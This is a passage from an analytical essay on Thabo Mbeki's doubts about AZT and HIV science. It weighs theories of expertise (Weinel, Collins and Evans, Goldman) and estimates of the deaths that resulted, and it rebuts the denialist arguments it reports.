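Cherry's count shows that Mbeki could conclude little from the volume of his reading. If the 1,500 pages he sent to Makgoba had all been ten-page journal articles, they would have amounted to 150 articles, about 2% of the 6,472 that Cherry counted. The invented advocate who collects 50 papers out of 6,000 is in much the same position. The count does not itself show that scientists agreed, because Cherry did not sort the articles by their conclusions and many must have been about other uses of the drug. The stronger point against the review is that it left out articles from the five years in which doctors had begun giving AZT to pregnant women.

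The health economist Nicoli Nattrass later checked the standing of *Current Medical Research and Opinion*, which other journals cited 1,148 times in 2004, compared with 159,498 times for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Citation totals favour journals that publish more, and a minor journal can print a sound paper. But the gap is evidence against calling this one "very senior", which was Mbeki's reason for trusting the article.

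The row on credentials is less one-sided than it looks, because Duesberg was eminent. A scientist who shared a lift with him in Pretoria in 2000 described him to Weinel as both "the denialist" and "a giant in retrovirology", the study of the family of viruses to which HIV belongs. The scientist distinguished Duesberg's early work from his later claims, which a list of his honours does not do. Mbeki's history of the debate also seems to have come from the sceptics. Duesberg and Rasnick wrote in *Genetica* that scientists had accepted the virus as the cause of AIDS in 1984 without delay or review. But Duesberg published his first challenge in 1987 and argued his case in *Science* the following year.

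Weinel points out that most of the scientists' reasons in this comparison are no more technical than Mbeki's. Maartens and Williamson assessed the pharmacology, but Cherry looked at the journal and the dates of the references. Mbeki relied on ubiquitous discrimination, the social sense that everyone has. Weinel thinks that scientists also have a better ability, which he calls domain-specific discrimination and which they acquire through immersion in their field. It lets them judge claims by the field's social knowledge, such as whom colleagues take seriously and which journals they respect.

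Cherry does not fit this account well. He was a zoologist, so he knew what a good review looks like, but he had no more contact with AIDS researchers than Mbeki could have had. To search for articles, he needed a database and some idea of why it mattered.

The dates also weaken the comparison. In October 1999 Mbeki cited only the lawsuits, the volume of literature and the warnings of "medical researchers". He praised the journal in February 2000, and most of his remarks about credentials and heretics come from April and May, when he was defending his interest in people who denied that HIV causes AIDS. These may not be the reasons he first doubted AZT. Several of the scientists' comments date from 2007 to 2009, after the outcome was known. The contrast is probably real, but it rests on a few statements made at different times and partly about different questions.

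### What remains unknown

Nobody has established which papers Mbeki read before his speech of 28 October. Journ-AIDS's *AZT Toxicity* records that a press officer for the presidency said a few days after the speech that Mbeki had "a thick set of documents" and had visited many websites, including the World Health Organization's. Cherry later received documents that Mbeki had downloaded from a website for AIDS sceptics. Myburgh suspects that Mbeki began to read widely only after the speech, while Brink wrote on Politicsweb that the manuscript of his own book had prompted Mbeki to investigate AZT. Bialy does not make clear whether Mbeki read the *Genetica* paper before or after the speech.

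Another journalist, Anita Allen, said she sent Mbeki a dossier on AIDS in mid-1999. This may or may not be the Duesberg Dossier. Weinel's interviewee said the specialists' meeting took place two months after Mbeki took office, which would be August, but also that it took place a couple of weeks before the speech, which would be October.

It is also uncertain when Mbeki first spoke to the sceptics. Nattrass writes that he seems to have been in close contact with Brink, Rasnick and Duesberg by the time he became president in June 1999. Weinel found no evidence that Mbeki talked to any AIDS sceptic before November 1999, and dates his first direct contact with Rasnick to January 2000. If Nattrass is right, Mbeki could draw on personal contacts as well as documents, although the specialists had rejected those contacts. Mbeki did not answer Weinel's repeated requests for an interview.

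### The estimated deaths and infections

Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimated the harm done by the government's policies between 2000 and 2005. They compared the share of people who received antiretroviral drugs with the share they thought the country could reasonably have treated.

For adults, they took the number of AIDS deaths each year as the number of people who needed treatment, and multiplied it by the difference between the share who could have been treated and the share who were. In 2004, 320,000 people died, about 10% of those in need received treatment and 40% could have, so the estimated loss was 30% of 320,000, or 96,000 lives. For babies, they multiplied an assumed 60,000 infections a year by the gap in coverage and by nevirapine's 47% effectiveness. In 2004 that gave 60,000 × 35% × 47%,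 or 9,870 preventable infections.

| Year | Adults treated, actual and feasible | Lives lost | Mothers and babies given nevirapine, actual and feasible | Infant infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3%, 5% | 5,400 | 3%, 5% | 564 |
| 2001 | 3%, 10% | 18,900 | 3%, 15% | 3,384 |
| 2002 | 3%, 20% | 49,300 | 3%, 25% | 6,204 |
| 2003 | 3%, 30% | 78,300 | 5%, 35% | 8,460 |
| 2004 | 10%, 40% | 96,000 | 10%, 45% | 9,870 |
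| 2005 | 23%, 50% | 86,400 | 30%, 55% | 7,050 |
| Total | | 334,300 | | 35,532 |

A "life lost" here means someone died about 6.7 years earlier than they would have with treatment. At 45 lost years for each infected baby, the two losses total at least 3.8 million years of life.

The totals depend heavily on the feasible shares, which Chigwedere and colleagues chose themselves. They set these shares below what neighbouring countries with similar epidemics achieved by 2005, when Botswana was treating 85% of people in need and Namibia 71%. If South Africa could have reached only 40% of adults by 2005, the estimated loss falls to 226,800 lives, and at 70% it rises to 503,300. Under other assumptions, the number of infant infections ranges from 18,000 to 62,000. The 47% is probably an underestimate, because the Ugandan trial compared nevirapine with a little AZT rather than with no drug.

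Cost does not explain the whole gap. The maker of nevirapine offered it free for five years from 2000, but the government restricted its use. It also obstructed a $72 million grant that the Global Fund, an international financier of AIDS programmes, had awarded to KwaZulu-Natal province in 2002.

These estimates cover the harm done by the government's whole policy on antiretroviral drugs, which began with the dispute over AZT. Only 564 of the infant infections fall in 2000, the year the government dropped AZT. Weinel calculates that pregnant women waited almost 22 months, from October 1998 to August 2000, for the government to accept any antiretroviral drug. He attributes only the last six months directly to its misrepresentation of what experts thought, because it said throughout that it could not afford the drugs. If 5% of mothers had received AZT during those six months, and it had prevented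 37% of infections, about 550 fewer babies would have acquired HIV. The later and larger losses came from hostility to antiretroviral drugs in general, which the health minister was still calling poison years afterwards.

According to AIDSTruth, Nattrass separately estimated that providing the drugs nationwide at the rate of the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy, would have prevented about 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007. Her estimate of deaths is close to that of Chigwedere and colleagues but covers a longer period. De Saille notes that in 2016 Mbeki disputed the figure of 330,000.

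A later model, in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, estimates that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths in South Africa from 2000 to 2014. It could have prevented 2.20 million if the country had promptly followed international guidelines and most people with a diagnosis had taken the drugs. The difference of 480,000 deaths is larger than the earlier estimates, partly because the model compares the country with a best case and includes the years after Mbeki left office in 2008.

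## Did reading without immersion cause Mbeki's error?

Mbeki had no specialist knowledge of AZT and he misjudged the drug, but this does not show that his lack of specialist knowledge caused the error. Weinel came close to saying so in his 2009 essay. Weinel wrote that if Mbeki had asked experts, he would have learned that the vast majority thought the benefits of antiretroviral drugs in pregnancy largely outweighed the risks. He would also have learned that the critics he trusted were a tiny minority, that some had hardly any direct experience of HIV or the drugs, and that scientists had often shown their theories to be wrong.

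This describes what Mbeki would have learned, not what he would have believed. Lack of immersion caused his error only if, with the same motives but real contact with AIDS researchers, he would have accepted their judgement of AZT.

### Other leaders and the advice Mbeki received

Hardly any head of government has spent time among AIDS researchers. The philosopher Robert Kowalenko, in *Thabo Mbeki, Postmodernism, and the Consequences*, points out that the AIDS sceptics' television programmes, articles and websites also reached leaders in other countries, none of whom accepted the sceptics' case. Lack of immersion therefore cannot by itself explain why Mbeki accepted it. Other leaders generally left the science to their advisers, whereas Mbeki read the papers and trusted his own judgement over the specialists'. A full explanation must include why he did so.

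Specialists also told Mbeki what they thought. The researchers he consulted in 1999 criticised Duesberg's papers, Makgoba sent him detailed counter-arguments in early 2000, and Cherry and his colleagues assessed the Perth Group's review. None of this changed his mind. Weinel could reply that a few letters and meetings are not immersion, which takes years. But if immersion must take years, the claim that Mbeki erred for lack of it is almost impossible to test, because no president has years to spare and a man who had spent years among AIDS researchers would probably have differed from Mbeki in many other ways.

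### Suspicion of Western science

Some scholars explain Mbeki's position by South Africa's history. Kowalenko reports the anthropologist Didier Fassin's view that Mbeki may have been giving the wrong answers but was asking the right questions. In 1901 the authorities forced black Africans out of District Six in Cape Town, on the unfounded claim that they were especially likely to carry bubonic plague. Nattrass notes that the apartheid state later used medical science to develop biological weapons against black leaders. Martin-Tuite writes in *Whose Science?* (2011) that some Afrikaner politicians publicly welcomed AIDS as a way of limiting the black population. A South African who knew this history had good reason to question official medicine.

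Mbeki himself linked the AIDS dispute to apartheid. In April 2000 he told world leaders that his critics wanted him to do "precisely the same thing that the racist apartheid tyranny we opposed did", by silencing dissident scientists. A 2001 letter to Makgoba, which Mbeki's office drafted and a provincial premier signed, compared the theory that HIV causes AIDS with the District Six removals and attacked "our slavish subservience to western science".

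Kowalenko concludes that Mbeki treated scientific dissent like political dissent, in which a minority has a right to be heard however small it is. He blames postmodern and postcolonial theories that regard Western science as one account of the world among many. He argues that such theories make people more open to denying that HIV causes AIDS, but hesitates to say that they caused Mbeki to do so, because the evidence does not establish this.

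His caution is justified. Mbeki's statements about Western science, like most of his remarks about heretics, date from after the speech of October 1999. The sceptics he relied on were mainly American and Australian. Nattrass pointed out to Kowalenko that Mbeki showed little suspicion of Western expertise in economics or technology. South Africa's history can explain why he found it plausible that scientists and drug companies were hiding something, but not why he singled out AIDS medicine.

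### Virodene

The government's support for Virodene may explain that better. The drug was based on an industrial solvent, dimethylformamide. In January 1997 the drug's promoters, Olga and Zigi Visser, told the health minister that their unofficial trial was going well but that "the AIDS Establishment" was blocking their research to protect drug companies' profits. The minister invited them to a cabinet meeting, where patients described their recoveries and ministers gave the Vissers a standing ovation. Mbeki was dismayed when the Medicines Control Council refused to let the trial continue.

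More than two years before he read Brink's article, Mbeki had heard that AIDS specialists were suppressing a rival treatment, and he had sided with the outsiders. According to Weinel, the journalist James Myburgh also claims that Mbeki and other leaders of the governing African National Congress backed Virodene with millions of rand until at least early 2002. If Myburgh is right, Mbeki was supporting a competitor of AZT while he questioned AZT's safety.

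Myburgh's evidence shows that Mbeki had a motive and, in Zigi Visser, a source of documents, but it does not show that he criticised AZT to help Virodene. That motive would also explain only some of what Mbeki said. The Vissers claimed that their drug eliminated HIV, so a wish to support it could explain his doubts about AZT but would hardly explain his doubts that HIV causes AIDS.

### Cost and politics

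The government had refused to pay for AZT for a year before Mbeki questioned its safety, so the safety argument may have been a convenient second reason. Weinel regards cost as a legitimate reason, because deciding how to spend public money is a politician's job. He says the government would not have been at fault under his model if it had not also insisted that AZT was unsafe.

Nattrass cites several studies from the time which found that preventing infections in babies would cost the health service less than treating the infected children. But ministers may have been thinking of later costs. Mbeki's spokesman, Parks Mankahlana, said that an uninfected baby whose mother died would become an orphan for the state to bring up. Costa Gazi of the opposition Pan Africanist Congress thought the government feared that rape victims would demand the drugs next, and then the four million or so people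 with HIV. Mbeki's biographer William Gumede gives an estimate of $2.4 billion to $3 billion a year for treating everyone with AIDS by 2010. When the cabinet approved a treatment programme in 2003, it cited cheaper drugs as a major reason.

Nattrass is not persuaded that cost was the real reason. That explanation would mean that Mbeki pretended to doubt the science and accepted ridicule at home and abroad to protect a budget his government could have defended openly. It would also mean that a cabinet willing to let children die for small savings changed its mind within a few years.

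Camp (2015), in *Thabo Mbeki's AIDS Denialism*, offers a political explanation in which Mbeki could have been sincere. She argues that his politics came before his reading, and that he went looking for opinions that supported his wider struggle against an economic order that kept Africa poor and dependent. If poverty caused AIDS, then rich countries and drug companies were to blame, and Africa needed its own solution.

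Camp relies mainly on other scholars' interpretations of Mbeki, and nothing she cites shows him searching for sceptical papers to suit a theory. He seems to have come across the debate in a newspaper article someone gave him. His government also followed the orthodox economic policies that he was supposedly resisting. Her explanation fits his 2000 remarks about poverty better than his 1999 speech, which was about a drug's side effects.

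### Whether these explanations compete with Weinel's

Suspicion of Western medicine, loyalty to Virodene and worry about cost could each explain why Mbeki wanted to believe one set of papers, but not why an intelligent man who worked through them with dictionaries still found them convincing. Weinel's account explains this, because Mbeki could not see that the journal was minor, that the references were old or that specialists had rejected the argument. A motive can lead someone to the wrong papers, and lack of specialist knowledge can then stop them from noticing the mistake.

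Mbeki's motives and his lack of contact with experts are competing explanations only if his motives were so strong that experts could not have corrected him. His letter of April 2000 suggests that by then they were. Weinel says Mbeki would have learned from experts that nearly all specialists considered the sceptics discredited, but Mbeki already knew this and took it as a sign of persecution. More contact would probably have given him more examples of what he saw as scientists refusing to listen.

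The months before the speech are less clear. Mbeki had not yet committed himself in public and was still asking South African specialists for advice. A longer acquaintance with people he trusted might have changed his view. But if Weinel's interviewee is right, Mbeki ended the contact himself because he disliked what he heard. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one about immersion: Mbeki's lack of specialist knowledge left him unable to correct a mistake he had other reasons to make.

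Weinel also came to see the mistake as less important to what followed. In his 2009 essay, he blamed it for about 35,000 infections in babies. In his 2010 thesis, he attributed only six months' delay to the government's misrepresentation of expert opinion. He concluded that the basic problem was political, because a handful of people around Mbeki could impose their choice on the country and good technical advice could not have stopped them.

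### Kowalenko's two objections

Weinel argued in 2007 that Mbeki should have given special weight to real experts such as Makgoba or Luc Montagnier, the co-discoverer of HIV. Kowalenko replies that Mbeki did give special weight to real experts, but to the wrong ones, Duesberg and Rasnick.

Scientists are experts only in particular fields. Duesberg was a distinguished virologist, but he had done no research on the question at issue in 1999, which was whether a few weeks of AZT did more good than harm to mothers and babies. Under Collins and Evans's rule, a scientist who speaks outside his specialism counts as a member of the public. Expertise also lapses. One South African AIDS researcher told Weinel that they were not an expert in another branch of medicine, despite having a master's degree in it, because they had done little work in it for years.

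This answer is convincing for AZT but less so for the cause of AIDS. HIV is a retrovirus, and Duesberg was an authority on retroviruses. Weinel accepts that a few people who are fluent in the field and know its social life still say the cause of AIDS is in dispute. An outsider therefore needs to know how many specialists hold each view, as well as whether a particular scientist is a specialist. If Mbeki had spent a year in Duesberg's laboratory, he would have had real contact with an eminent researcher but would probably have become more convinced that the sceptics were right.

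Kowalenko also objects that Collins and Evans define expertise without mentioning truth. Renaissance doctors trained together, worked together and recognised one another as doctors, but Kowalenko denies that they were experts, because they had too many false beliefs about the human body. He thinks an expert must know a good number of the central truths of a field. Without that requirement, he argues, the theory gives no way to tell good experts from bad ones and risks returning to the relativism it was supposed to replace.

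Collins and Evans deliberately left truth out, because decisions usually have to be made before the truth is known. Mbeki was trying to find out whether AZT was safe, so advice to trust whoever knew the truth would have been useless to him, since anyone able to follow it would not need an expert. Weinel similarly argues in his essay that the specialists may be mistaken but still give the best scientific advice available.

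This is a good defence of the theory as a guide to whom to ask, but it does not explain why the sceptics were wrong. The evidence for that comes from the trials. Babies whose mothers took AZT acquired HIV much less often than babies whose mothers took a placebo, which is very hard to explain if, as the Perth Group said, the body cannot turn AZT into its active form. Weinel can use that evidence too, but his theory then explains only how Mbeki misjudged the state of scientific opinion. If the specialists had been as wrong as Renaissance doctors often were, a president immersed in their field would have shared their error.

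### Brink's reply to Weinel

Anthony Brink replied to the 2009 essay on the same website, in *Martin Weinel's critique of Mbeki*. He argued that Mbeki had only passed on researchers' warnings and asked for an inquiry, and had not tried to settle a medical question. Brink also conceded a mistake about the lawsuits Mbeki mentioned, whose details he had supplied. He later learned that the English case had been withdrawn and that nobody had pursued the American ones.

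He argues mainly that immersion would have misled Mbeki. He says specialists ignore papers that threaten the accepted view because they have built their careers on it, and that someone who learns from them learns to ignore those papers too. His example is thalidomide, which doctors prescribed to pregnant women while Widukind Lenz and William McBride were warning that it caused birth defects.

Brink supports this with statements by leading South African scientists. Glenda Gray, who helped run an HIV research unit in Soweto, called AZT "harmless". Salim Abdool Karim of the Medical Research Council said in November 1999 that no new evidence of its adverse effects had appeared in the past year. Gary Maartens called it "nauseating" that the regulator was even reviewing the drug.

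Some of these statements were wrong. In September 1999, a month before Mbeki's speech, a French team led by Stéphane Blanche reported in *The Lancet* on 1,754 mothers and babies who had received AZT, alone or with a similar drug. Eight children showed signs of damage to their mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy, and two of them died. A president who read this paper after a professor had told him AZT was harmless would have had reason to trust the professor less. Weinel allows for this danger in his thesis, where he says that specialists' judgements can suffer from bias and "group think".

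But Brink chose his quotations to make the specialists look foolish, and other specialists were more careful. Desmond Martin, whom he also quotes, had acknowledged AZT's toxicity in their newspaper exchange. Scientists Weinel interviewed openly acknowledged that preventive treatment might, in rare cases, kill a child, but they supported it because it would save many more.

Brink does not make that comparison. He lists the damage AZT can do to blood, muscle and liver cells, and points out that a supplier of laboratory chemicals puts a skull and crossbones on a 25-milligram bottle. He quotes researchers who called the drug very toxic, though several were writing about adults who took it for long periods. He also reads Weinel as saying that AZT is unquestionably safe in pregnancy, but Weinel wrote that its benefits outweighed its risks.

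The harm in the French figures has to be weighed against the infections AZT would have prevented. Eight of 1,754 children, or about one in 220, had signs of damage. On the health minister's own assumptions, AZT would have prevented about nine infections in every 100 births, or roughly 20 for each child with signs of damage. Even if the true rate of harm had been several times higher, the benefit would still have outweighed it. Thalidomide is a poor comparison because doctors gave it for sleeplessness and morning sickness, so it had no benefit that could justify a serious risk to the baby.

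Brink avoids the comparison by denying that AZT has any benefit. He says that it cannot act on the virus, and that no properly controlled study shows that babies exposed to it do better. But the placebo-controlled trials found fewer infections among exposed babies, and infection was the outcome that mattered. Like the papers Mbeki read, Brink's reply contains genuine findings that do not support his conclusion.

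### Activists who taught themselves

Other people without scientific training read about AIDS and judged the evidence much better than Mbeki did. *Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how patients and campaigners in the United States taught themselves virology and the design of drug trials in the 1980s. Nattrass sees a strong resemblance between their self-teaching and Mbeki's evenings with his dictionaries.

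The American activists then went to scientific conferences, argued with researchers and won seats on the committees that planned government-funded trials. They helped change the rules on who could join a trial and which other medicines participants could take. Many had serious doubts about AZT. Its early trials left the long-term benefits unclear, and activists disagreed bitterly about whether the benefits justified the side effects. Nattrass writes that by 1999 combination treatment had proved effective, AZT had been shown to protect babies, and opposition to the drug survived mainly on fringe websites.

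South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign began on 10 December 1998, when about 15 people in Cape Town collected signatures for cheaper and more widely available HIV drugs. It ran courses in "treatment literacy", which taught people with HIV how the virus works and what each medicine can and cannot do. Vuyiseka Dubula learned in 2001, at age 22, that she had HIV. She joined the campaign as a volunteer, later organised its teaching materials and became its general secretary in 2008.

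Martin-Tuite, however, describes the campaign as committed to mainstream science from the beginning, with members in the professions who could obtain expert knowledge and pass it on. Most people on its courses probably had a good popular understanding of HIV rather than primary source knowledge. They did not have to decide which papers to trust, because people who knew the field had already done so.

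The campaign is most useful for testing the rival explanations, because its leaders shared some of Mbeki's suspicions. Many had fought apartheid, and in 2001 they fought the drug companies in court alongside his government. One founder, Zackie Achmat, brought 3,000 capsules of generic fluconazole, a drug for infections that accompany AIDS, from Thailand to South Africa. According to Camp, they cost a fiftieth of the price of Pfizer's capsules. Achmat concluded that Pfizer was charging too much, not that fluconazole did not work. Distrust of Western companies and memories of apartheid were therefore not enough to make someone reject AIDS medicine.

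The comparison cannot show that contact with scientists made the difference, because the activists differed from Mbeki in other ways. Many had HIV and would suffer if they were wrong, whereas Mbeki said in 2003 that he knew of nobody in his family who had it. The activists also needed researchers' help to get treatment, so they had to keep talking to people who contradicted them, while Mbeki, as president, could stop.

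People who already trusted scientists were also more likely to seek them out. ACT UP San Francisco, a local group in the American activist movement, came to deny in the 1990s that HIV causes AIDS, although some of the world's leading AIDS doctors worked in its city. Its members could have had the same contact with these doctors as other activists had, but they did not want it.

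## What a non-specialist can judge instead

Thabo Mbeki and Michael Cherry both judged the Perth Group's review of AZT partly by non-technical signs, such as its length, the journal that published it and the age of its references. Weinel therefore had to explain why Cherry's judgement was better.

He starts from the point that nobody can call a scientific question controversial without deciding who is credible. A person who says scientists disagree about a drug is treating at least two of their views as worth hearing. The historian of science Steven Shapin pointed out that almost anything can affect credibility. If a medical researcher who warns against cholesterol eats a full English breakfast every day, a neighbour may know something relevant that the researcher's colleagues do not. Everyone can judge credibility, but some people have much better information for doing so.

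### What specialists know about one another

In Weinel's view, specialists who go to the same conferences and hear the same gossip acquire domain-specific discrimination, or social knowledge of their field, along with their technical knowledge. One AIDS researcher he interviewed was in the United States when French and American laboratories were disputing who had discovered HIV. The researcher knew people on both sides, heard from them about a quarrel over some specimens, and remembered that the dispute took three or four years to settle. Someone with these memories would not have believed, as Mbeki did, that scientists closed the debate about AIDS in 1984.

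The best list of what such knowledge contains is in a footnote to *Rethinking Expertise*, which gives eleven things that gravitational-wave physicists considered when deciding whether to take someone's experiment seriously. Collins and Evans classed five as local discrimination, which comes from dealing with particular people, and six as ubiquitous discrimination, the social sense that everyone has. Weinel argues instead that all except nationality require close knowledge of the field.

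| What the physicists considered | Collins and Evans's class | What an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Faith in the experimenter's skill and honesty, from having worked together | Local | Nothing |
| Personality and intelligence | Local | Very little |
| Reputation for running a huge laboratory | Ubiquitous | The laboratory's size, but not its reputation |
| Work in industry or in a university | Ubiquitous | The answer, from a quick search |
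| Previous failures | Ubiquitous | Only those that reached print |
| Inside information | Local | Nothing |
| Style and presentation of results | Ubiquitous | The style, but not what is normal in the field |
| Psychological approach to experiment | Local | Nothing |
| Size and prestige of the university | Ubiquitous | Both, roughly |
| Place in scientific networks | Local | Co-authors and conference talks |
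| Nationality | Ubiquitous | The answer, usually |

An outsider with a search engine could therefore learn something about most items on the list, but often wouldn't know how to interpret it. Physicists may count a job in industry for or against an experimenter, and the outsider can't tell which. The items that are easiest to look up are poor guides. Nationality has no bearing on whether a detector works, and the prestige of Peter Duesberg's university would have counted in his favour, though he was wrong to deny that HIV causes AIDS.

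Weinel suggests testing this ability with a version of the imitation game that Collins took part in. The judge would ask how each player would choose between two contradictory claims, instead of asking technical questions. If a well-read outsider passed, that would be evidence against Weinel's view that the ability comes only with immersion.

Weinel would not let people with only ubiquitous discrimination decide, for policy purposes, whether a scientific question is open. The specialists already knew everything that had impressed Mbeki and had discounted it, so his opinion added nothing to theirs. Weinel would admit outsiders with unusual local information. Shapin imagined Martin Fleischmann, the co-founder of cold fusion, owning shares in a mine that produced palladium, the metal used in the experiments. Fleischmann's stockbroker would then know something important that his fellow scientists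 did not.

In rare cases, ubiquitous discrimination is enough. *Transmuted Expertise* uses the Moon landings as an example. Physical scientists who defend the landings as real tend to mention technical details, such as the way the dust settled or the loss of radio contact behind the Moon, all of which NASA could have faked. NASA would have had much more trouble keeping everyone involved quiet, and the Soviet Union would gladly have exposed a fraud. This argument is better than the technical one, and anyone who knows roughly what the Cold War was can follow it.

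### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, the number of other experts on each side, and other experts' assessments of the two (including their credentials). The Parliament of Australia's guide turns these into questions for legislators, such as "who has the numbers on their side?"

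Novices can rarely judge the arguments themselves, because only specialists can check the premises. Goldman thinks they can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns against relying on quick or polished answers, since lawyers coach their witnesses. Someone with beer-mat knowledge can notice when an objection goes unanswered, but noticing that a reply misses the point takes at least popular understanding. Someone who reads the research papers can also check whether they support what an expert says about them. Counting replies would not have helped Mbeki, because the Perth Group answered every criticism that Cherry's team made.

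The number of experts on each side matters only if they are at least partly independent of one another. Suppose expert A accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A's acceptance then favours a claim by 4 to 1. To find out what expert B's agreement adds, the novice multiplies those odds by this ratio:

P(B accepts, given that A accepts and the claim is true) ÷ P(B accepts, given that A accepts and the claim is false)

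If A is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the odds that A is right are 4 to 1. If B is equally reliable and reaches a view independently, B will agree with A 80% of the time when A is right and 20% of the time when A is wrong. B's agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 4, to 16 to 1. If B always copies A, B's agreement is just as likely when A is wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. The same is true if B agrees with A only 40% of the time, provided that the rate is the same whether A is right or wrong. Followers who always agree with a guru therefore do not make the guru more credible, however many there are.

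A second expert's agreement is extra evidence if that expert could have noticed the first one's mistake, either by doing a separate experiment or by examining the first expert's reasons critically. A novice who knows only a beer-mat fact, such as "most doctors recommend this drug", knows that many experts agree but not whether they reached that view independently. A good popular account of AZT would have mentioned that separate trials in the United States and France, in Thailand and in West Africa had all found fewer infections. Readers of the papers could also see that Duesberg and David Rasnick wrote together, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two separate critics.

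Credentials summarize other experts' opinions, because a university awards a degree when its staff are satisfied with the candidate. Anyone can read a person's title, but a novice needs some popular understanding to know which questions the qualification covers. Reading more papers helps a little by showing what a person has worked on recently.

Experts' interests are what a non-specialist can judge with the least knowledge of the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the analyses paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. A novice can still reasonably prefer the expert with nothing to gain, if there is one. In the AZT dispute, the drug's manufacturer had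 an interest in defending it, and Zigi Visser, who may have given Mbeki the article that started his doubts, was promoting a rival treatment.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Novices can use them, even though checking an expert's past answers seems to require the same expertise, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may become easy for everyone to check later. Only an astronomer can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, anyone can check a mechanic's claim that a new part will make a car start. Beer-mat knowledge is enough to check such predictions, and people who have seen an expert succeed repeatedly can also put some trust in those whom the expert trains.

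In many disputes, a non-specialist cannot check the experts' track records. A juror cannot investigate the witnesses' past predictions outside the courtroom, and the long-term effects of a new drug may take decades to appear. In 1999, nobody could have had a track record of predicting AZT's effects on people 30 years after they received it as babies.

### Backing the majority

In 2002 the philosopher Ward Jones argued that laypeople who have to choose between dissident scientists and the majority should back the majority. The two sides usually have similar training and have seen much the same evidence, so someone who can't assess that evidence has no reason to think the dissidents have interpreted it better. Dissidents are sometimes right, but a layperson who backed every dissident would be wrong far more often than one who backed none.

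Dissent is also weak evidence because of the way science rewards its members. Collins and Weinel point out in *Transmuted Expertise* that scientists give their greatest honours to people who hold on to a scorned idea and are eventually proved right. A few able scientists will therefore defend unpopular theories for decades. They may be behaving properly as scientists, but a minister would be unwise to base policy on their theories.

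The main objection is that a whole community can share a bias. Shapin studied the phrenologists of nineteenth-century Edinburgh, who agreed about features of the brain partly because of local politics. Goldman notes that researchers in a field may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence because they compete for the same money. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

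A shared bias limits how strongly experts' agreement supports a claim. Suppose there is one chance in ten that something about a field would lead all its members to accept a particular claim even if it were false. Their agreement can then favour the claim by at most 10 to 1, whether there are 1,000 experts or 2,000. But 10 to 1 is still a good reason to side with the majority. If experts are as biased as other people, then dissidents are just as biased, and so are the laypeople trying to choose between the two sides.

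The objection is more serious when there is specific evidence of bias. For some time, British expert committees declared the weedkiller 2,4,5-T safe, although farm workers who used it disagreed and many other countries had already banned it. The committees later changed their minds. Weinel concludes that outsiders should compare experts in several countries, which anyone can do from published decisions. According to *Defending Expertise*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of one of Collins's later books, Collins accepts that non-specialists may sometimes know enough to recognise that someone is distorting the normal scientific process.

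### Weinel's four criteria

The majority view is most useful to a minister when scientists have largely settled the question, so people who want to block a policy have a motive to make the question look open. A tobacco executive once wrote that "doubt is our product". Weinel defines a genuine scientific controversy as one that the relevant scientific community would accept as real. In an inauthentic one, the public argument does not reflect uncertainty among the specialists.

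Weinel thinks people can tell the difference through sociological discrimination, which is general knowledge of how science works. This includes knowing, for example, that a few contrary papers may go on appearing for decades after specialists have settled a question. Sociological discrimination describes Cherry, a zoologist, better than domain-specific discrimination does, and it is much easier to acquire. Weinel would like schools to teach it, and mentions pilot projects in Brazil that introduce pupils to the sociology of scientific knowledge.

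He puts part of this knowledge into four criteria, and a dispute that fails any of them counts as inauthentic:

1. **Explicit argument.** Specialists are arguing with one another about the claim, which requires more than the existence of some contrary papers.
2. **Expertise of the claim-maker.** The people making the claim have mixed with the specialists and learned the field, whatever their titles.
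3. **Constitutive work.** The claim rests on scientific work such as experiments, theory or systematic observation.
4. **Conceptual continuity with science.** The people making the claim intend to keep as much of existing science as their findings allow.

#### AZT

Weinel used the AZT dispute to test the criterion of explicit argument. He looked for critical papers in the writings of Anthony Brink, one of the drug's most vocal opponents, who could reasonably be expected to cite the best evidence against it. Brink relied most on four papers, but according to Weinel their authors all supported giving AZT to protect babies. Brink quoted one team's warning that the drug might increase children's cancer risk in later life, but left out the next sentence, which said that the immediate need to treat a potentially fatal disease should outweigh that risk. Stéphane Blanche's team, which had reported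 damage to children's mitochondria, recommended that doctors continue to use AZT alone.

A reader with no contacts among AIDS researchers could have found the papers the critics cited, read them to the end, and discovered that the critics' evidence came from people who disagreed with them. Primary source knowledge was therefore more useful in this case than Weinel generally allows.

The Perth Group's review was the only scientific paper Weinel could find that opposed AZT. A database search found 157 publications on AZT and toxicity from January 1994 to late October 1999. He does not report what each of the others concluded, so we can infer that dissent was rare but not that everyone else agreed.

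He also checked what regulators and health agencies had decided. South Africa's Medicines Control Council and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had licensed AZT to prevent infection in babies, and the World Health Organization listed it as an essential drug. An FDA advisory committee discussed the safety of such drugs on 4 October 1999, three weeks before Mbeki's speech. Its members acknowledged that they could not know the effects over 20 or 30 years, but the transcript shows no disagreement about the balance of risks and benefits. Such decisions are the easiest evidence for an outsider to find and understand.

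Weinel applies the criterion about expertise to Mbeki himself, who kept questioning AZT's safety after the Medicines Control Council reported in February 2000. In Weinel's view, Mbeki was by then making his own technical claim without the expertise to do so. Weinel accepts that reading does not always mislead, and that Mbeki might have agreed with the specialists if he had trusted textbooks instead of papers from the internet. He says this would have been a matter of chance. But textbooks usually set out what specialists agree on, so a novice who consults one first is following a sensible rule.

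#### The MMR vaccine

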